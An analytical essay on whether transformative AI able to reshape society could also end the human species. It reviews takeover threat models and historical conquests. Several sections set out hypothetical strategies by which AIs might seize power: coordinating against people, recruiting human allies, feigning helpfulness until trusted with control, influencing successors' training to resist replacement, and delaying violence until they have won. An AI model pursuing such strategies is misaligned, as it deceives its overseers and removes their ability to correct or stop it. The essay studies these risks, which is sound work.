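# From Transformative AI to Human Extinction: Why a System Able to Reshape the World Could End the Human Species

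## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change human society about as much as farming or the Industrial Revolution did. Some people who expect such AI also claim that any system able to change the world that much would be able to end the human species by killing everyone, if it chose to. People can accept this claim without believing that any AI will ever make that choice, and those who reject it may still fear AI for other reasons, such as what governments might do with it. Whether the claim holds depends partly on what "transformative", "extinction" and "chose" mean, and writers on the subject often use these words loosely.

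### Transformative AI

The foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, adopted the term "transformative AI" to specify what it wanted to fund. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky also gave a longer definition that is easier to check. AI would qualify if it could, without human help, do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that went on to drive such a transition. It would also qualify if it could do the work behind most full-time jobs as of 2016, or behind more than half of all wages, for roughly what it costs to employ people. Surveillance systems, autonomous weapons and other technology with AI at its core would also count if they became the main driver of such a transition.

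The inclusion of surveillance is a problem for the extinction claim, because a surveillance system could remake politics everywhere without being able to plan, build anything or act outside the job people gave it. Karnofsky wanted a broad term, so his leaves open whether the AI is conscious or has emotions, and it requires less than artificial general intelligence (a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can) or superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work). But the term defines AI by its effect, and we can't infer much from that about what a system could do against people. Steam power, for example, transformed the world even though steam engines had no ability to act against anyone. If "transformative" refers only to a system's effect, the step to extinction fails for at least some of the AI the term covers.

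The size of the change is also easy to underestimate. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, found that most newcomers to the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because they had heard talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change in these measures after the Industrial Revolution was far larger than the changes brought by the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

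In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, a later post on the blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky starts instead from what the AI can do. He describes a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, meaning AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA could be one system or a collection, with some AIs writing papers, others designing manufacturing processes and others managing or judging the work. Karnofsky leaves open how large the speed-up would be.

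An AI that can do the research behind new technology in general is a much better starting point for the claim, because it can presumably do the research behind weapons too. Karnofsky listed devastating bioweapons and robot armies among the possible results. People might use them for their own purposes, or AI systems might manipulate people into using them. But extinction would take more than research, and a system that automates laboratory work may still need people to run mines and power stations.

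Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, split the term into three levels. All of them require "practically irreversible" change, which no motivated group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is:

| Level | Reach of the change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
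| Narrowly transformative | Mainly one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | As broad, and extreme enough to shift the measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Karnofsky's term "transformative" corresponds to the radical level in this ranking, and the extinction claim concerns that level. The ranking puts electricity above nuclear weapons, which makes sense for a ranking of social change. But how many people a technology could kill is a separate measure, and a technology can rank high on one without ranking high on the other.

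Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also observed that no single technology clearly produced either revolution. Each came from a cluster of technologies, and AI may also be a cluster. The phrase "if it chose to" implies a single decision-maker, but thousands of separate systems from rival firms might transform an economy without having any way to act together.

### Extinction and the outcomes that people confuse with it

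Human extinction is the death of every human being. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use the term in this strict sense in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. A disaster that kills billions does not amount to extinction while anyone survives. If the survivors cannot reproduce, extinction comes only when the last of them dies. To cause extinction, a disaster has to reach people on ships in mid-ocean and at Antarctic research stations as well as those in cities.

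Existential catastrophe is a wider term than human extinction. *Existential Risk* uses a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that covers both premature extinction and the permanent, drastic destruction of the potential for a desirable future. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gave examples in which people live on. In one, an oppressive regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, and most people from then on live very badly. In another, a war or pandemic reduces a much smaller humanity to subsistence, and advanced civilisation never returns. Greaves also pointed out that the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if intelligent, sentient successors replaced humans and flourished. The claim examined here is about whether the deaths could happen, not how to value the outcome.

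In an AI takeover, AI systems seize effectively all power against the wishes of the people they were built to serve. A takeover does not require anyone to die. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, raised the possibility in January 2026 that AI systems could control the world while still depending on humans for key physical work. AI systems might command the armies and the banks, for instance, while human crews keep repairing the power lines.

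Disempowerment means that humans are alive but can no longer decide their own future. A takeover would cause it, but a slower process might too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that AI could displace people step by step, without any coordinated bid for power, until institutions no longer depend on them. People might still hold elections and live comfortably while AI systems made every important decision and nobody had a realistic way to regain control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, contrasts this gradual process with the sudden seizure of control in older accounts. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that the process could plausibly end in extinction, because human flourishing takes a large share of the world's resources, but that further claim needs its own argument.

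Public statements often group these outcomes together. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, uses "existential" for risks of extinction or of "an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity". That category is reasonable for deciding what to work on, but a probability for the whole category also covers outcomes in which people survive. Two people who give the same figure may therefore disagree completely about whether anyone would be left alive.

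### Five links from transformation to extinction

Spelled out, the route from transformative AI to extinction has five links.

1. The AI can transform society.
2. It can overpower humanity, even if people everywhere combine to stop it.
3. It can do without human labour.
4. It can reach the last survivors.
5. It does so, by aim or as a side effect of something else.

The claim is that an AI with the ability to transform society would also have the abilities to overpower people, outlast them and find the last of them. Extinction itself needs the killing to happen as well. In the language of probability, the chance that the whole route comes true is

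P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1 to 3) × P(5 given 1 to 4).

If each of the five factors were 0.8, a value used only for illustration, their product would be about 0.33. Five steps can therefore each be likely while the outcome that requires all of them is less likely than not. The word "given" matters just as much, because an AI that can run an entire industry without people is probably also better at finding survivors. Someone who estimates the probability of each ability separately and multiplies the results will therefore tend to get too low an answer.

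AIs could do without human labour if they formed what *Planned Obsolescence* calls a self-sufficient AI population. This means AI systems, together with their chips, factories, power supply and robots, that could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. AIs that killed everyone before reaching that point would also cause their own end. The robots must already exist and be in place, however capable the AIs are.

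Planned Obsolescence later proposed a scale for this kind of independence. At "adequacy", machines in a sector can produce some output with no people involved. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow the sector more than removing the humans would. At "supremacy", removing the humans would speed it up. According to the newsletter, every major sector would still produce nothing without people. Even adequacy might not sustain an AI population, because chips could fail faster than the machines replaced them.

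The five links describe only one route to extinction. As Sienicki and Sienicki noted, blocking a necessary step lowers the risk from that pathway but leaves others to examine. An AI that caused a lethal accident, or whose aims did not depend on its own survival, could kill everyone and then stop working. Self-sufficiency matters most for an AI that still has goals to pursue after humans are gone. Very fast growth of machine-run industry might also make the whole planet unlivable, so that no search for survivors would be needed. These exceptions weaken any argument that extinction is impossible because one link fails, but they do not show that the links hold.

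### Ability before motive

In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argued that AI of the PASTA kind could defeat humanity if, "for whatever reason", it were pointed toward that goal. He put off the question of why it might be, although much of the public argument starts with why an AI would want to kill anyone. "Defeat" in that post means that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so even if the argument is right, extinction is only one of several possible outcomes.

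Karnofsky chooses this order because he puts the burden of proof on the builder. Few things on Earth could end civilisation if they "tried", so anyone about to build one should have to explain why it would be safe. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show how probable a catastrophe is. Governments have kept nuclear arsenals for decades without fighting a nuclear war, and we can't tell from the size of the arsenals whether that record reflects safety or luck. We would have to examine the governments' motives and safeguards.

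There is also a practical reason. If no AI could reach the last survivors, its aims would matter very little for extinction, though they would still matter a great deal for takeover. People can also study distances, populations and supply chains now, while a future AI's aims will depend partly on training that has not yet happened.

Ability and motive are not fully separate. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* assumes AI systems that coordinate with each other against humanity, and coordination depends on the systems' aims as well as their abilities. A very large number of AIs with conflicting aims would have far less power than the same number acting together. Assuming coordination in order to discuss ability therefore means assuming part of the motive.

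The word "chose" need not imply that the system feels anything. The game program AlphaZero selects chess moves that make it more likely to win, and nobody thinks it resents its opponent. Sienicki and Sienicki argued that catastrophe requires neither consciousness nor hostility. A system may select actions because they help it complete a task, and more resources or continued operation can help with many tasks. They added that this does not make every capable AI seek power.

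Karnofsky's example in the PASTA post is an AI that is rewarded in training whenever it gains control of more electric power, and ends up pursuing electric power for its own sake. It might kill people because they stood in its way, or because its power plants ruined their environment. Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* tells a longer story, in which companies reward AIs for results that look good to human judges and unintentionally train them to mislead those judges. Both accounts are hypothetical, and neither involves hatred.

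### What each kind of evidence can settle

Sienicki and Sienicki warned that support for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the rest, and the evidence on this subject is spread across the steps. Theoretical arguments mostly concern the move from transforming society to overpowering it. They can show what follows from assumptions about numbers, speed and coordination, but not that those assumptions will come true. Past conquests and extinctions give some idea of how often the defeated survive, but none of these cases involved conquest by an AI system.

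Feasibility studies examine whether AI could kill even the last survivors. One example is *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article by a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its work on military strategy. It concludes that extinction "wouldn't be that easy". Such studies can compare known dangers with the size and spread of the human population, but they are less useful for assessing means that nobody has invented. Engineering analysis examines whether machines could keep their own supply chains running, and can identify which human jobs machines would have to take over first.

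Tests and incidents come closest to direct observation. They show what existing AI systems can do and what they sometimes do against instructions, but a later system with more power may behave differently. For now, researchers can only make reasoned estimates of whether an AI in full control would let people live, because no such AI has been available to study. Surveys record what informed people believe about the whole route from transformative AI to extinction, and their value depends on whether respondents had extinction in mind or something broader. Economic models can't supply the probability of extinction because they take it as an input when calculating whether the benefits of building such systems would justify the risk.

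## The theoretical argument that AI able to transform society could overpower it

Steam power and electricity transformed society, but neither could have taken over the world. Any argument that transformative AI could overpower humanity must therefore rest on some property that AI would have and they lack. The usual arguments rest on four. AI might be able to plan and do research in every field, so one system could write software, trade shares and design weapons. It might act without a human operator, whereas a power station eventually stops if its staff walk out. People can copy software very cheaply, so one capable system could become millions. Those copies might coordinate against people, both with each other and with other AI systems.

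AI able to transform society would have some of these abilities. PASTA, Karnofsky's term for AI that automates science and technology, can do research by definition. AI that did most paid work for about the price of employees would also have to operate without constant supervision. Software can be copied, although the supply of chips limits how many copies can run at once. The argument is most likely to fail at coordination, which doesn't follow from any of this because the AI that transforms an economy may be many separate systems.

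### Winning by intelligence

In the best-known version of the argument, AI wins because it is far more intelligent than its opponents. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the relevant abilities "cognitive superpowers", and the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* recaps them. A superintelligence could do AI research to produce a still better system. It could break into software across the world, manipulate people and make a great deal of money quickly. It could develop weapons that are cheap and quick to build but able to defeat human armies. It would also plan well enough to avoid attempting a takeover that people could detect and stop. These abilities reinforce one another, since money buys chips that can be used for more AI research. A single system might be enough, in which case there would be little need for AIs to coordinate.

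Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares brought this version to a wide audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book, they argue that even small intellectual advantages compound quickly, and that AI's advantages are unlikely to be small. One example is speed, since a transistor can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. Suppose a transistor had to switch 1,000 times to match a single firing of a neuron. At a billion switches a second, it could still match a million firings every second, 10,000 times the neuron's rate. An AI that thought at that speed would get through a year of human thinking in about 53 minutes. Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer the figure of 1,000 as a prediction, so the example only illustrates how much faster than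 humans an AI might think.

Fast thinking helps most where thinking is most of the work, as in mathematics or programming. Elsewhere the AI would have to wait for physical processes. Cells take time to divide, concrete takes days to harden, and a ship needs weeks to cross the Pacific. An AI that planned very well would need fewer experiments and could run many at once, so the delay might shrink a lot, but nobody knows by how much.

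There are also things that no amount of thinking can reveal. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) questioned the common assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded. They considered a mind with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that still has to obey the laws of physics. Any limit on such a mind also applies to everything less intelligent. Tiny errors in measuring the weather, for example, grow until a forecast is worthless, so no planner could schedule an operation around a particular storm a year ahead. Defenders of the argument can reply that an AI doesn't have to predict everything, since a strong chess program beats people without foreseeing the whole game. But in chess both sides start with equal forces, and an AI at the start of a conflict might control very little.

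Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, dispute this step. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They distinguish capability from power and attribute human power to the use of tools rather than to raw intelligence. The human past supports them. People with brains like ours lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed, and during most of that time they had little more control over their surroundings than other large animals. They gained more control later, as they accumulated tools, knowledge and institutions.

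This is a good reason not to assume that a very intelligent AI would be unstoppable, but it is less reassuring about an AI that starts with everything people have already learned and gets its tools from its owners. Such an AI's power depends on its access to bank accounts, laboratories, factories and other computers. Narayanan and Kapoor list many ways to restrict access, including audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and the rule of "least privilege", under which each system can reach only what its task requires. Companies would have to choose to use these methods even when doing so costs them money. If a company instead gives a capable AI unrestricted access to its business, the AI becomes powerful without having to do anything to gain that power.

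### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky wrote a different version for readers who doubt that superintelligence is possible or would matter much. He said in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, that one can make the entire case for extreme concern while assuming that AI will never be smarter than a human. AI would only have to match the most capable people and then become very numerous. Wiblin, the interviewer, regretted that people raising the alarm had talked so much about superintelligence and so little about the number of AIs, since many listeners stop paying attention when they hear the word "superintelligence".

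The example in Cold Takes begins with a single AI system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. Developing such a system takes far more computing than running it. Developers first "train" a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers over an enormous quantity of data, and the chips that did this work are then free to run copies of the finished model. The calculation is short:

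copies running for a year = training operations ÷ (operations per second per copy × 31.5 million seconds)

Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 operations, or basic pieces of arithmetic, and that running each copy takes 10^14 operations per second. Dividing 10^30 by 10^14 gives 10^16 seconds of work by one copy. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the computing power used for training could run about 320 million copies for a year each.

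Karnofsky calculates that "several hundred million" AI workers would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. They could increase their number by doing well-paid work to rent more chips, and by researching ways to run more copies on the same chips. Karnofsky thinks this could quickly lead to billions of copies.

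Both inputs come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated the computing needs of future AI partly by comparison with the human brain. The report's ranges are very wide, and Karnofsky picked values to fit transformative AI arriving around 2036. A tenfold error in either input would produce a tenfold error in the answer.

Real training figures published since then are much lower. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. That limit is 10,000 times lower than Karnofsky's figure. On his assumption that each copy takes 10^14 operations per second to run, it would be enough for only about 32,000 copies, roughly the staff of one large company.

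But 10^14 was a guess about future systems, and current models probably need much less computation. At 2×10^12 operations per second, the same 10^26 operations give about 1.6 million copies. This lower figure is also an assumption, but it can be roughly checked. A language model needs about two operations for each parameter (one of its internal numbers) that it uses in producing a token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters at a time. That would mean 0.9 trillion operations per token, so a copy running at 2×10^12 operations per second would write about two tokens a second, a little slower than most people talk. Commercial services usually run models faster than that, so a company could run fewer, faster copies with the same total output.

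| Operations available | Operations per second per copy | Copies running for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 (Karnofsky's example) | 10^14 | About 320 million |
| 10^26 (ceiling for most 2026 Claude models) | 10^14 | About 32,000 |
| 10^26 | 2×10^12 | About 1.6 million |
| 10^28 (100 times the computing) | 2×10^12 | About 160 million |
| 10^29 (1,000 times the computing) | 2×10^12 | About 1.6 billion |

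The last two rows matter because a company can use more computing than went into one model. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip in recent years, can do about 10^15 operations per second. If it spends 40% of its time on useful work, it can run around 200 copies at the assumed number of operations per copy. About 8,000 such chips could then run 1.6 million copies, 800,000 could run 160 million, and 8 million could run 1.6 billion. In practice the numbers would be lower, since chips running language models often sit idle until data arrives from memory. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov estimated that training an Opus 4 model took about 25,000 H100s' worth of computing, and suggested that Anthropic's largest models used more than 10^26 operations.

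Karnofsky's formula uses training compute as a stand-in for the chips that an AI's owner has available. This works when training a new model takes most of those chips. If training needs less compute, the formula gives a smaller population even though the owner still has all the chips. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in what models can do, and an algorithm that does the same work with fewer operations allows more copies per chip. Low training compute is therefore poor evidence that an AI population would stay small.

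A copy also counts as a worker only if it can do a worker's job. Karnofsky assumes human-level ability, so his arithmetic cannot show that any particular model has it. A million copies are less varied than a million people. One person can often do what another can't, but every copy of a model has the same blind spots, and an opponent who finds a trick that works on one copy can use it on the rest. On the other hand, copies need no recruitment or schooling, and an improvement to one can be applied to all of them overnight.

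### Minds without bodies

Karnofsky argues that a few hundred million AIs could be dangerous even without bodies, because they could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and earn money through research and trading. In a thought experiment on Cold Takes, he imagines a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming, and Karnofsky thinks they should feel the same about AIs without bodies.

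The thought experiment makes it easy to believe that such a population could do great harm. It is less clear that they would win, partly because the people on the other planet own their computers, whereas AIs run on machines that belong to someone on Earth. Karnofsky expects that a large population of AIs would find some way to protect itself from being switched off, but the number of copies does not support that expectation.

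Relying on hired humans is also a weakness, because they could stop working, or change sides once they understood the plan. But they might do whatever the AIs paid for, as employees of criminal organisations often do without knowing who the boss is. Robots would remove this weakness if they could do enough of the work.

### When machines run production

Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, tries to specify how much work would be enough. She applies her scale of adequacy, parity and supremacy to AI research and AI production, the two sectors she expects to set the pace for all the others. She uses "AI production" to mean everything that goes into making and running AI systems, from power plants to chip factories and their equipment suppliers.

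In April 2026, Cotra thought AI was very close to adequacy in research and would not have been shocked to learn that it was already there. She guessed that parity might follow a couple of years later. With parity, there would effectively be millions of researchers working on AI instead of thousands, and she thought supremacy in research would take less than another year. The resulting AIs could probably learn new skills from far less data, including the skills needed for mining, electrical engineering and controlling robots. Automating production would then mainly require building enough machines and putting AI into enough places.

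Cotra gives two reasons why takeover would be easy once AI had reached supremacy in production, the point at which human workers only slow things down. First, making a chip from raw ore requires such a range of physical and scientific skills that AIs better than people at all of it would also be better at practically any physical task with a measurable result, such as launching something into space or blowing something up. Second, she expects that every country would by then rely completely on an automated military. She concludes in the Planned Obsolescence post that taking over the world would be "trivial" for AI systems "if they wanted to".

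It is hard to see how people could win a war against opponents who did all the mining, manufacturing and transport better without human help. The claim about armies is weaker, because it predicts what governments will choose. A government could keep human soldiers and human-operated weapons even if they were less efficient, the way many governments keep unprofitable domestic steel plants open. But it would be under pressure to automate, since a rival that automated everything would have a stronger army.

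Production supremacy is also far beyond the threshold for transformative AI. AI could meet Karnofsky's definition by doing the work behind more than half of all wages while human technicians still kept the chip factories running. Cotra's argument is therefore about a later stage, and it applies to transformative AI only if transformative AI leads to that stage. By November, Cotra (2026) judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI was already greatly speeding up research at Anthropic, but faster research does not by itself automate physical work such as mining.

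### The case that people keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, instead class AI as a "normal" technology, a category in which they include electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products from them, and people adopting those products. In their account, each stage happens at its own speed, and society is affected only after the last. They therefore expect transformation to take decades, with people and organisations in control throughout and a growing share of human jobs consisting of controlling AI. They don't claim to know what would happen after that.

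If they are right, AI could transform society without production ever reaching the point where removing people would help. Narayanan has held to this view as AI has improved. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) put AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. He called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

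In a September 2026 note, Narayanan wrote that AI was writing nearly all the code at many companies and teams, but they still needed engineers and were releasing software only moderately faster. He expects the same in other fields, with people handing over any task they can specify and keeping the work in between, which is hard to define but necessary. He considers this human bottleneck "essential for remaining in control". He thinks the balance "can break" with fully automated self-improvement, and he would rather see regulation target that than the amount of computing companies use.

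Despite their different general outlooks, Narayanan and Cotra both think the danger rises sharply when AI research no longer needs people. Cotra expects companies to reach that point within a few years. Narayanan is not convinced that automating research task by task leads there, and he has argued that even recursive self-improvement need not produce superintelligence, since the main obstacles lie outside the AI. A company that automated its entire research staff would still have to wait for chip deliveries and building permits, and its customers would still have to decide whether to trust the product. These delays could slow everything down a great deal, but they would not make the AI itself less capable.

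Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that claims about superintelligence combine a view about direction with a view about speed. Slow change gives people more time to notice and fix problems, which makes a takeover harder, but it could still end in an economy run almost entirely by machines. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree about timing and also about how AIs that "swamp humans in population size and cognitive power" would treat people. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so a forecaster can doubt that it will come in the next few years and still take that kind of future seriously.

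### Rival AIs

Many companies and governments will have advanced AI, and each might stop the others from bringing down civilisation. Karnofsky accepts that this balance of power is a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about AI, but he thinks it fails if AIs in general have aims that differ from people's and are willing to coordinate. In that case, he argues in Cold Takes, the relevant comparison is between the total number and resources of AIs and those of humans.

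That reply assumes what is in dispute. Suppose that five companies each run 100 million copies. If one company's AIs turn against people, they face 400 million other AIs as well as all of humanity. If all five groups turn together, people face 500 million AIs with none on their side. The outcome depends on who sides with whom, since the total number of AIs is the same in both cases. Karnofsky's post says little about how AIs would form an alliance, beyond a footnote suggesting that they could open email accounts and write to each other. Sending messages is surely the easy part, because each AI would also have to believe that the others would not report it and would keep their promises after winning.

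AIs might manage this better than people do, because copies of one model have the same training and probably very similar aims. Companies also use similar methods, so a flaw in them could give many models similar unintended aims. But the more alike the AIs are, the more a single successful safety technique would protect against all of them.

Karnofsky later put more weight on this problem. In July 2025, Wiblin asked Karnofsky, who was then working at Anthropic, how hard a takeover would be (80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*). He guessed that many of the obstacles would come from AIs having to coordinate, for example across different companies. He still thought people would be in serious trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons. Rebel groups who shared only an opponent have often brought down governments before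 turning on each other.

Having many AIs could also work in people's favour. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky described a future in which most AIs are safe and keep the dangerous ones in check, much as law-abiding people outnumber criminals. In a few months, a very large number of human-level AIs might do the equivalent of thousands of years of human research on making AI safe. The number of copies is as much a reason for hope as for fear, because it would make whoever has the loyalty of most AIs very powerful but doesn't determine who that would be.

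### Warning signs

Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that there would probably be some warning signs of an AI takeover, but that they might not help. Civil wars and revolutions have warning signs too, and people in them can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to succeed together.

By 2025 he had an answer that is harder to deal with. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he suggested that the best strategy for an AI that wanted power might be to wait, and to be helpful, honest and harmless in the meantime. People would put it in charge of more and more, let it write everyone's code and make it more capable, until it had no power left to seize. There would be no bad behaviour to notice. In a fully automated economy like the one Cotra describes, the AI would no longer need to wait.

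Watching what an AI does cannot rule out that it is secretly plotting, because a patient enemy and a trustworthy assistant behave in the same way. Good behaviour alone is therefore neither proof that an AI is safe nor evidence of a plot. Anyone who thinks a plot is likely needs other grounds, such as evidence from what the AI is computing internally.

Waiting would also be risky for the AI because, as Wiblin pointed out, its developer or a competitor might replace it with a new model that did not share its aims. Karnofsky agreed that this could give the AI a deadline. It might then try to influence the training of its successors so that they would take its side. He said this would in some ways require the AI to solve the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI to have the aims its maker intends. Progress by human safety researchers would add to the pressure to act soon. An AI in a hurry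 would have to act while it was still weak, and some AIs would probably misbehave foolishly and get caught.

Karnofsky therefore thinks that if people can make takeover extremely difficult while AI is still at roughly human level, they can get useful work out of it and prepare for what comes next. Once AI is far beyond that level and set against people, he thinks people "are just in a lot of trouble". The outcome depends much more on timing in this later view than in an argument based only on the number of copies.

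The same interview contains a reason to distinguish takeover from extinction. Karnofsky thinks a biological weapon, which features in many stories about AI takeover, would be among the worst options for an AI at this early stage. Unless the weapon was far deadlier than any known pandemic, the AI would control nothing, and everyone would be furious and alert to the danger. Survivors could shut it down or stop trusting AI with anything important. An AI seeking power would therefore have good reason to avoid mass killing until it had won.

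## What history shows about conquest, extinction and survival

Past conquests and coups show how strong a group had to be to take power and how many people it killed in the process. The extinctions humans have caused are examples of one species ending others, and humanity's long survival is evidence of how dangerous nature is. None of these is a close match for AI, and some of the differences make AI look more dangerous and others less.

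### Small forces and large empires

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 13 horses and a few cannons. By August 1521 he had taken the capital of the Aztec empire, which ruled several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He invited the emperor, Atahualpa, to a meeting in the town of Cajamarca, and Atahualpa came with thousands of attendants who had left their weapons behind as a sign of goodwill. Pizarro's men killed at least 2,000 of them, took Atahualpa hostage and lost hardly anyone. Tens of thousands of Inca soldiers camped nearby scattered without a fight.

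In a 2020 post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used these conquests to argue that an AI might take over the world from a weak starting position. He added the example of Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand men and by 1513 had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, sometimes from enemies with more cannons than he had. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world even if it has few resources, knows little about its opponents and is only somewhat ahead of them in technology and cunning. Better software for drones and missile defence, along with good propaganda, might therefore be enough for an AI to take over without nanobots or superhuman persuasion.

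He was arguing that an AI could take over without becoming stronger than the rest of the world combined. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described military takeover as a diplomatic process in which conquerors win one battle, gain allies from it and use them in the next, so they never have to face all their opponents at once.

Cortés's campaign fits this description well. According to the American Historical Association's *Some Interpretive Ideas*, he lost two thirds of his men when he fled the Aztec capital in June 1520, and recovered with the support of local people who hated its rulers. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without native allies. The city-state of Tlaxcallan, which had resisted the Aztecs for decades, supplied tens of thousands of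 experienced warriors, food and a safe place to retreat to. By Kokotajlo's figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors took part in the final assault.

The Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire was more a revolt by the empire's enemies than a victory of 500 people over several million, though a small group of foreigners ended up in power. Kokotajlo suggested that an AI takeover might also look like a war between humans, in which the winning side's AI advisers gradually became the real rulers. But allies want something in return, and the people of Tlaxcallan expected to keep running their own affairs, because the Aztecs had usually taxed the peoples they defeated without governing them directly. Tlaxcallan did keep some autonomy for the rest of the century. An AI that planned to kill everyone would have to hide the plan from its human allies for as long as it needed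 them.

Some readers of Kokotajlo's post thought disease explained more of the conquests than he allowed. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites an estimate that epidemics brought by Europeans killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox struck only after Cortés had fled the Aztec capital, that it killed his allies too, and that disease played no part in Albuquerque's victories. The last point is weaker because Albuquerque took ports without conquering the empires behind them. Peru is also difficult for Kokotajlo's argument, because Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. An AI might find the world in similar disorder, or cause the disorder itself, but we can't infer much from Peru about a society that is healthy and at peace.

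The conquerors also fought one another. Cortés defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fell into civil war. Kokotajlo takes this as evidence that AIs could conquer the world while competing fiercely. These cases show that conquerors can succeed without perfect coordination. But the quarrelling Spaniards shared a language and a religion, and most could expect to gain more from the conquest than from stopping it. Rival AIs might have much less in common.

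These are the expeditions that succeeded. When someone asked Kokotajlo about failures, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen other parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He reasonably answers the charge of cherry-picking by pointing out that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell. Still, the cases show only that such conquests are possible, and Kokotajlo, who notes that he is not a historian, says they don't prove anything about AI.

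### Surrender and occupation

An invader can conquer a country while killing few of its people if the rest surrender. The Existential Risk Observatory made this point in a reply to RAND's study of extinction, using the German invasion of the Netherlands in 1940. By its account, the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 of the country's 9 million people, about one in 7,800, and the rest then surrendered.

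On 14 May 1940, a German general threatened to bomb Rotterdam unless it surrendered that afternoon, and planes attacked before the deadline, according to the Anne Frank House's *Germany bombs Rotterdam. The Netherlands surrenders*. Germany then threatened Utrecht as well, and the Dutch commander signed the surrender the next day.

The number needs some correction. DutchNews' *First official list of victims of Rotterdam bombing published after 82 years* (2022) reports that the list of 1,150 dead covers five days of fighting in the city and includes 125 German soldiers. The toll for 14 May alone was 711, within the range of 650 to 900 civilian deaths given in *German and Allied bombing raids on the Netherlands (in numbers)* by NIOD, the Dutch institute for war studies. But about 2,300 Dutch soldiers also died across the country during the invasion. Adding them to the roughly 800 civilians on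 the Rotterdam list gives just over 3,100 deaths, or 0.035% of the population. That is nearly three times the Observatory's figure but still very small.

The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 forced a Dutch surrender partly because Germany had also sent about 750,000 soldiers, and the Dutch army could not have held out for long. Most Dutch people also expected to survive the occupation, and many felt relieved when the fighting stopped. Few people would surrender to an enemy they knew meant to kill them all. An AI could force a surrender this easily only if it could already carry out its threats and people believed it would spare them.

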